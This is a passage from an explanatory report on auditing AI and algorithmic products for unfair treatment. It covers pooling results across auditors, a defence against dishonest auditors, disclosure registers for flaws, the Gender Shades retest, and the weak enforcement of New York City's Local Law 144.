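Suppose each attribute divides people 80 to 20, independently of the others. Each new attribute splits every combination in two, which multiplies the sum of s² by 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each combination also gets half as large a share of the queries, so the variance is multiplied by 2 × 0.68 = 1.36. Each new auditor also brings more queries, which reduces the variance, but by less each time. The second auditor doubles the number of queries, while the tenth adds only 11%.

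The table applies these formulas to the gap between two groups. It shows the standard error as a percentage of the standard error for an auditor working alone.

| Number of auditors and attributes | Answers shared after testing | Queries split equally among all combinations in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 82% |
| 3 | 63% | 79% |
| 5 | 51% | 83% |
| 8 | 42% | 104% |
| 10 | 38% | 126% |

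An equal split gives too few queries to the people who matter most to the overall estimate. With five attributes, 33% of people are in the majority on all five, but they get only 3% of the queries. In this example, eight auditors who plan this way get a less precise estimate than one auditor alone. The simulations showed the start of the same pattern. The error fell as the number of agents rose from two to four, then barely improved or got worse with five.

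De Vos and colleagues also proved that the variance of an equal split grows without limit as attributes are added, provided that at least one combination always contains 1/(2m) of the population or more. That combination's share of the population then shrinks slowly, while its number of queries falls much faster. All 31 ways of choosing from five attributes met this condition in each of their three data sets, but it doesn't always hold. With three independent attributes that each divide people evenly, every combination contains 1/8 of the population, which is less than the required 1/6. An equal split then does no harm, because each combination's share of the queries matches its share of the population. In the formula, 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) equals 1, so adding an attribute carries no penalty.

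Auditors can still plan together in other ways, such as agreeing on a format for recording answers or checking that somebody is testing each group, before drawing their own samples. An equal split also makes sense if they want a separate result for every combination of traits, such as older women with disabilities, and care less about the overall gap.

### Two clean results that add up to a large gap

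Totals are easier to share than raw queries, but adding them up can give a surprising result.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 points |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) | 65 points |

Suppose Auditor 1 tested applications for warehouse jobs, most of which are accepted, and Auditor 2 tested applications for management jobs, most of which are rejected. Nearly all the group A applicants applied for warehouse jobs, and nearly all the group B applicants applied for management jobs. Neither auditor finds any difference between the groups, but their combined totals show a gap of about 65 points. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in each part.

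Whether the tool is unfair depends on where this mix came from. If the auditors invented the applications, the 65 points only reflect their choices. If the applicants are real, group B does get far fewer jobs, and somebody should find out why its members apply for the jobs that are harder to get. They may prefer management. But if the company's software shows warehouse vacancies mainly to group A, that sorting may be discriminatory, and neither auditor could have found this alone.

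Auditors should therefore share totals for each type of case as well as the overall numbers. Nobody could tell from the bottom row alone that the tool treats the groups equally within each job. If each auditor shared only the gap they found, nobody would notice that group B was concentrated in the job with few acceptances.

Biswas and colleagues add up the auditors' totals because this gives the same answer a single auditor would get from all the queries. The separate results can be unreliable. When 20 simulated auditors had similar data, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap covered a range of 14 points. When their data differed greatly, the range was 181 points, and many found a gap in the wrong direction. But the combined total is only as representative as the combined data, so adding up 20 samples of young applicants still can't measure the gap among older ones.

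### When one of the auditors lies

Shared totals are also easy to fake. Suppose a third auditor joins the two above and falsely reports that the tool accepted 300 of 300 people from group B. The combined figure for group B becomes 319 of 410, or 78%, and the gap shrinks from 65 points to about 5. The others can't disprove the report because they never see the queries behind it. They also can't be sure it is false just because it is extreme, since honest auditors can have unusual samples.

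A dishonest auditor might work for the company, be one of its contractors, or benefit from the discrimination. Biswas and colleagues tested this threat on a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic. The model flagged as toxic 21% of comments that mentioned Christians and 44% of those that mentioned Muslims. They counted a model as fair if the gap was no more than 5 percentage points. When 20 honest auditors and two dishonest ones combined their results, the totals made this model look fair.

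One standard defence against dishonest auditors is to take the median of the auditors' results, so that extreme reports have little effect. This works badly when honest auditors test different kinds of people, because unusual but honest results then have little effect too. For example, honest results from an auditor who works with a small minority could be indistinguishable from false ones.

Biswas and colleagues therefore designed Auditopus, a system that compares each auditor with their own past reports. It works in rounds:

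1. Each auditor sends the model 300 queries, drawn at random from their own collection.
2. They share only four running totals: how many queries concerned each group, and how many of those received a positive decision.
3. The other auditors check whether the new results fit that auditor's earlier ones. They compare the share of queries about each group and each group's rate of positive decisions.
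4. They give less weight to results that don't fit, then add up the weighted totals to estimate the gap.

An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection, so their results change little from round to round. The simulated liars can be detected because they adjust their numbers each round to cancel out what the honest auditors have just reported. If S is the largest mismatch, measured in standard deviations, the report gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)². A mismatch of 1 gives a weight of 1/4. The system caps S at 8, so the weight never falls below 1/81 and no report is ignored completely.

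The researchers tested the defence with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. They used the toxicity model and a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. All six cases were unfair by the 5-point standard, so every verdict of "fair" was wrong.

| What the test compared | True gap | Wrongly judged fair without a defence | Wrongly judged fair with Auditopus |
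|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: Christian and Muslim | 22.8 points | 95% | 0% |
| Toxicity: Christian and Jewish | 19.0 points | 99% | 0% |
| Toxicity: Black and white | 6.0 points | 97% | 78% |
| Labelled a nurse: men and women | 27.2 points | 95% | 0% |
| Labelled a physician: women and men | 14.8 points | 97% | 0% |
| Labelled a teacher: men and women | 6.3 points | 100% | 9% |

The average error fell by 78% on both data sets, from about 16 points to 3.4. Auditopus never passed the models with large gaps, even when nearly half of the auditors were dishonest. But it often failed when the true gap was close to the threshold. In the comparison of Black and white people, it classified the model as fair in half of the runs even when every auditor was honest, because it also reduces the weight of honest results that vary by chance. The resulting average error of 1 point was enough to reach the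 threshold. Auditors could avoid some of these mistakes by publishing the estimated gap and its uncertainty instead of only a verdict.

The defence also assumes that somebody vets the auditors, so that one liar can't join under several names. It further assumes that the liars don't coordinate, that the honest auditors' data together represent everyone the model serves, and that the company can't distinguish auditors' queries from ordinary ones.

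The most doubtful assumption is that liars keep changing their numbers. The system's formula would soon give more weight to an auditor who claimed in every round that the model accepted everyone from group B than to a typical honest auditor, whose results vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues reply that a consistent liar can't adapt to what the honest auditors report. But a company that knows its model's true gap could tell an accomplice roughly how big a lie to tell, and the experiments didn't test this.

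As a simple extra safeguard, every auditor could save their queries and let someone independent rerun a random sample. The answers wouldn't match perfectly, because models vary their output and companies update the models, but 300 invented acceptances would be hard to attribute to those causes.

### Private data, leaked tests and copied mistakes

Many auditors can't share raw queries because these contain medical records or real job applications. They can usually still share totals, which are often enough to measure a gap between groups. A very small total can identify someone, for example if a hospital reports on its only patient from a particular group. To prevent this, auditors can combine small groups before sharing or add a little random noise to the totals, which makes them less accurate. So that others can replicate an audit, they can publish invented cases that resemble the private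 ones.

A shared test may also reach the company that makes the product. The company could then correct the product's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, advises evaluators to document their methods, data and the exact version they tested, but to withhold details that would enable misuse or undermine the evaluation.

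Auditors can publish some of their test cases and keep the rest secret. For example, they could write 400 cases in the same way and publish 200 for outsiders to examine. If a later version of the product does much better on the published cases than on the secret ones, the company has probably tuned it to the published cases.

Too much secrecy makes an audit less useful. The shopping evaluators whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered, how the auditors had reached their findings, and what had gone wrong. Government institutes are trying to agree on common methods. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an international network of evaluators has completed its first joint guidance, which should make their results easier to compare. But participants at a meeting AISI described thought that what evaluators should share was still an open question,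 because openness about methods can help others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

Using the same methods can also lead auditors to make the same mistakes. If ten auditors use a list of names that signal age as well as race, all ten could reach the same wrong conclusion about race, and pooling their results would make that conclusion look more certain.

The best protection against repeating one another's mistakes is for at least one auditor to design a test before seeing the others' work. Sharing raw data can also expose mistakes, as it did when Uber found that one volunteer in the Consumer Reports study had used the wrong setting. When auditors share only their conclusions, others can repeat a mistake but have no way to find it.

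### Confidentiality and competition

Auditors hired by companies may not be free to share their findings. In the 2022 survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 16 of 43 auditors said they needed to be able to publish their reports but could not. Some companies also restrict who can read a finished audit. Raji and colleagues note that HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing its audit results.

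Third-party auditors have a large advantage in sharing findings because no client contract restricts them. A hired auditor could ask for a clause that permits sharing methods and descriptions of faults without naming the client. Others could then look for the same fault elsewhere, although they might recognise a client with an unusual product. A legal duty to disclose would be more reliable. In the survey, 82% of respondents favoured such a duty. About half of those in favour wanted auditors to release their full code, methods and results, and the rest wanted only the main figures.

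Competition also discourages sharing. A firm that has spent months building a good test has little reason to give it to a rival, and academics may hold back data until they have published their own papers. Publishing might help a firm's reputation, since every auditor named as a leader by more than one survey respondent had published at least one audit. But respondents could only name auditors they had heard of, so this doesn't prove that publishing brings in customers.

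Paid firms also compete for clients who may prefer a lenient auditor. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they inspected. A similar fund for AI audits could make sharing a condition of payment. Firms would then lose less by sharing, because their income would no longer depend on pleasing the companies they audit.

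### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Telling other auditors about a flaw can help attackers if the details leak before the company has fixed it. Deng and colleagues borrowed a compromise from computer security called staged disclosure, which reduces this risk by giving the company a set period to fix the flaw before the finder publishes. The finder's private report should contain enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all.

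Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up companies' software fixes.

AI products make this procedure harder. Programmers can often show that they have removed an ordinary software bug, but after a supposed fix, a language model might still give a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. Companies also change models without telling users which version they are using, so a second auditor may not be able to reproduce the original problem.

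How long an auditor waits before sharing a finding should depend on who would benefit from the details. Instructions for making a chatbot help with a cyberattack are useful to criminals, which is a good reason to wait. Evidence that a hiring tool rejects older applicants is of little use to an attacker, and every week of secrecy exposes more applicants to the tool. An auditor could share that finding with other auditors immediately and publish it as soon as the company has had a chance to point out mistakes.

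### Shared registers of flaws

A register collects reports in one place so auditors can see what others have found. Several already exist, including the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database, but they aren't very compatible with one another. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed used different categories, and their forms had between 7 and 53 questions. Eight of the systems shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure, and only three let people report anonymously.

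Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI to connect these systems, building on a proposal for disclosing AI flaws that many of them published in 2025. Someone reporting a flaw answers between six and about 30 questions. The tool suggests developers, security agencies and databases to notify, and the reporter decides which to contact. It then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. If a case involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

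A large store of reports on unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by passing reports on without keeping them. When it went online as a demonstration in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues said it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They have not yet tested whether it gets flaws fixed faster.

One of its partners is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), which has long helped companies handle security flaws that affect several of them. According to CMU, recent US federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. A clearinghouse limited to cybersecurity could help with attacks on AI systems but might not accept a report that a hiring tool discriminates, whereas FLARE-AI accepts both kinds of report.

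Auditors should use registers to find leads, not to measure how common a problem is. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, so complaints can help auditors decide where to look. But Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad roads. An AI product that mainly harms such people could have few reports against it, and auditors who always started with the most-reported products might never test it.

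## Do outside audits change the products they test?

The best-studied case of companies responding to an outside audit is Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of face-analysis products, because researchers tested the companies' products again after new versions came out.

### Gender Shades, before and after

In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii got a person's gender wrong, using a set of photographs in which women and people with darker skin were well represented. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to about 35% for darker-skinned women.

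The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before The New York Times published the story. IBM improved its results in time for the lead author to present them alongside the study. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies released new versions within seven months. It retested their products in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

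| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
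| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The products became more accurate overall as the gaps between groups shrank, so the companies did not have to reduce accuracy for one group to improve it for another.

### How much of this was due to publicity?

IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. Error rates also fell most where the audit had found the most errors, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve.

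The comparison with Amazon and Kairos also has weaknesses. Nobody had measured their products in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked Amazon because police forces used its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a large gap, perhaps because nobody had published figures for its product, or because a small company needed more time.

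A stronger study would test ten companies' products, publish the results for five chosen at random, and then retest all ten, but the auditors would have to keep quiet about faults they had found in the other five. Without such a study, it is reasonable to believe that Gender Shades sped up the repairs at IBM and Microsoft, but nobody can say by how much. It is also hard to say how much the volunteers' findings influenced Instacart's decision to end its price tests, because the company was under other pressure too.

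A company can also improve its score more than its product. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence. In the retest, the rate was 17%. The repairs also covered only the task the auditors had tested, which was guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found racial differences in a different task, face matching.

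IBM created a new problem when it tried to fix its training data. To make the data more diverse, it collected photographs from the website Flickr of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition data set.

### New York's law on hiring tools

The Gender Shades audit depended on researchers who chose a target and attracted publicity. New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

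Employers in the city who use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require testing for age or disability bias, so an audit that met every requirement could miss the discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges.

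If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, two groups could do equally well by that measure while one gets nearly all the interviews.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 after publishing that figure.

### How employers could decide they weren't covered

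DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer whose recruiter looks at a tool's ranking and then reads some of the CVs can decide that the ranking is only one factor among several and that the tool doesn't need an audit, even if the recruiter almost never reads the CVs at the bottom.

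Since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, the absence of an audit doesn't prove that they broke the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) calls the law's definition of covered tools "gameable" and quotes an interviewee who blamed lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law. Lawmakers originally planned to put the audit duty on the companies that make the tools but moved it to employers.

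Groves found only about 20 employers in New York City that had published an audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The difference doesn't measure lawbreaking, because not all of that software ranks or rejects people, and some of the companies may not have used it for jobs in New York.

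Auditors told Groves that the law had given them a standard test and led some companies to adopt broader checks on their AI. But Groves concludes that it failed to make hiring fairer. It didn't require employers to fix anything, and it brought far less publicity than Gender Shades had. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the reports, and few job applicants would search that long.

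### What the published audits left out

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can make the results much less certain. Suppose a tool accepts 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, and the auditor leaves out another 200 people whose group is unknown. If all 200 belong to group B, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 400 ÷ 1,200 (33%) to 600 ÷ 1,200 (50%), depending on how many of them the tool accepted. The impact ratio, which the auditor reported as 0.8, could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

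Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to come from a single group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data if they don't have enough real applications, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that uses no data from its own applicants, even though it sets its own cut-off score.

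### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

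The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Neither count covers employers that published no audit, because the department drew its list from researchers' collections of published audits.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more carefully and to ask employers to demonstrate their tools, but refused to look for violations that no one has complained about or to study why so few people complain. This refusal leaves the biggest gap, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it. Timko and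 Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. This could change. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in general because it has more money, more staff and a new commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

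### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor and usually pays them. Raji and colleagues reviewed evidence from other kinds of auditing that gives good reason to distrust this arrangement, including findings on lenient car inspectors and on environmental auditors paid from a common fund.

The prospect of other work can tempt financial auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and was afraid of losing its business. Many people think this contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. One study found that financial auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy other services from them later. But another found that the chance to sell other services didn't affect the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

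Auditors can also be more lenient with sites they have inspected before, as an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found. Changing auditors regularly might help, but studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results. A new auditor has to learn how the company works, and with an AI product it might take months just to understand where the data comes from.

There is less direct evidence about AI audits. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The auditor may have been lenient, or bad results may have gone unpublished. An employer sees the result first, and after a bad one it can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. The public would then see mostly good results even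 if every auditor were strict.

### Test results as advertising

A company can use a critic's audit method to get a flattering result, without hiring a lenient auditor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited Amazon's face recognition to show that it was unreliable. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, later claimed that its own product was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by the ACLU's method. Citing the ACLU made the claim sound like an endorsement.

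Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the main objection to Clearview, which is how it obtained its pictures of people's faces. The company has faced legal action over this in California, Illinois and the European Union.

Companies also make broad claims about the audits that Local Law 144 requires. One hiring-tool vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". But the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group, and the law requires tests only for race and sex. An auditor could make such claims harder to make by adding a contract clause that requires the company to state what the audit left out whenever it summarises the result.

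### Accreditation, oversight and publication

Researchers have proposed several ways to make paid auditors more trustworthy, including accreditation, in which a professional body checks auditors' training and methods and can withdraw its approval. Among the auditing systems Raji and colleagues surveyed, every one that lets the audited company choose and pay a third-party auditor requires that auditor to be accredited. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who certified a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

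Auditors also need training to apply a standard consistently. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. But there is little evidence that strict government licensing improves quality, and licensing would reduce the number of auditors. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation, open to journalists and public interest groups as well as academics and firms.

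A second proposal is a board that oversees the auditors. After Enron collapsed, the United States created one for the auditors of public companies. One study found that its inspections raised the quality of audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. A board for AI could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, and could itself choose who audits each company. It would have to avoid rules so detailed that auditors merely tick boxes, a problem researchers have observed in accounting.

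Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships. This would be easier to introduce than having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. If an audit report stated the fee and any other work the auditor did for the company, readers could decide how far to trust it. But disclosure is a weaker remedy because it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client.

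Finally, a public register could hold all the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check it. They want the enforcing agency to keep every version in one place. The register could also encourage companies to fix problems. The US board that oversees financial auditors, for example, keeps some of its criticisms of a firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A year would be too long for a hiring tool, which could reject thousands of people in that time.

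None of these measures forces a company to change a faulty product. Groves argues that audit laws must produce meaningful results for the people affected and carry penalties too large for companies to treat as a cost of doing business.

### Which audits are compulsory now?

| Rule | Who has to comply | Date | Is an outside audit required? | Does it cover unfairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers who use covered tools | Since July 2023 | Yes, every year | Yes, but only by race and sex |
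| Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Since August 2023 for the first group | Yes, at least once a year | Partly, as a risk to fundamental rights |
| The EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Mainly companies that make systems for uses such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not for most listed uses, including hiring | Yes, including checks for bias in data |
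| US companies' commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Yes, but the commitment is voluntary | Not in the reported terms, which concern safety |

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms choose and pay their own auditors, but it limits conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess risks such as discrimination. The Act doesn't set a measure of unfairness such as the impact ratio, so two auditors could judge the same platform differently.

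Article 37 also does more than Local Law 144 to turn findings into changes. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations. It can reject one, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. The duty to respond is separate from researchers' right to data under Article 40.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would be more relevant to job applicants, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Even when the rules apply, a company that makes a hiring tool will normally assess the tool's compliance itself, which is a first-party audit. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need it under other laws.

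In the newer American commitment, the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled. Workday isn't one of the six, and a model safety audit wouldn't necessarily test how an employer's hiring tool treats older applicants.
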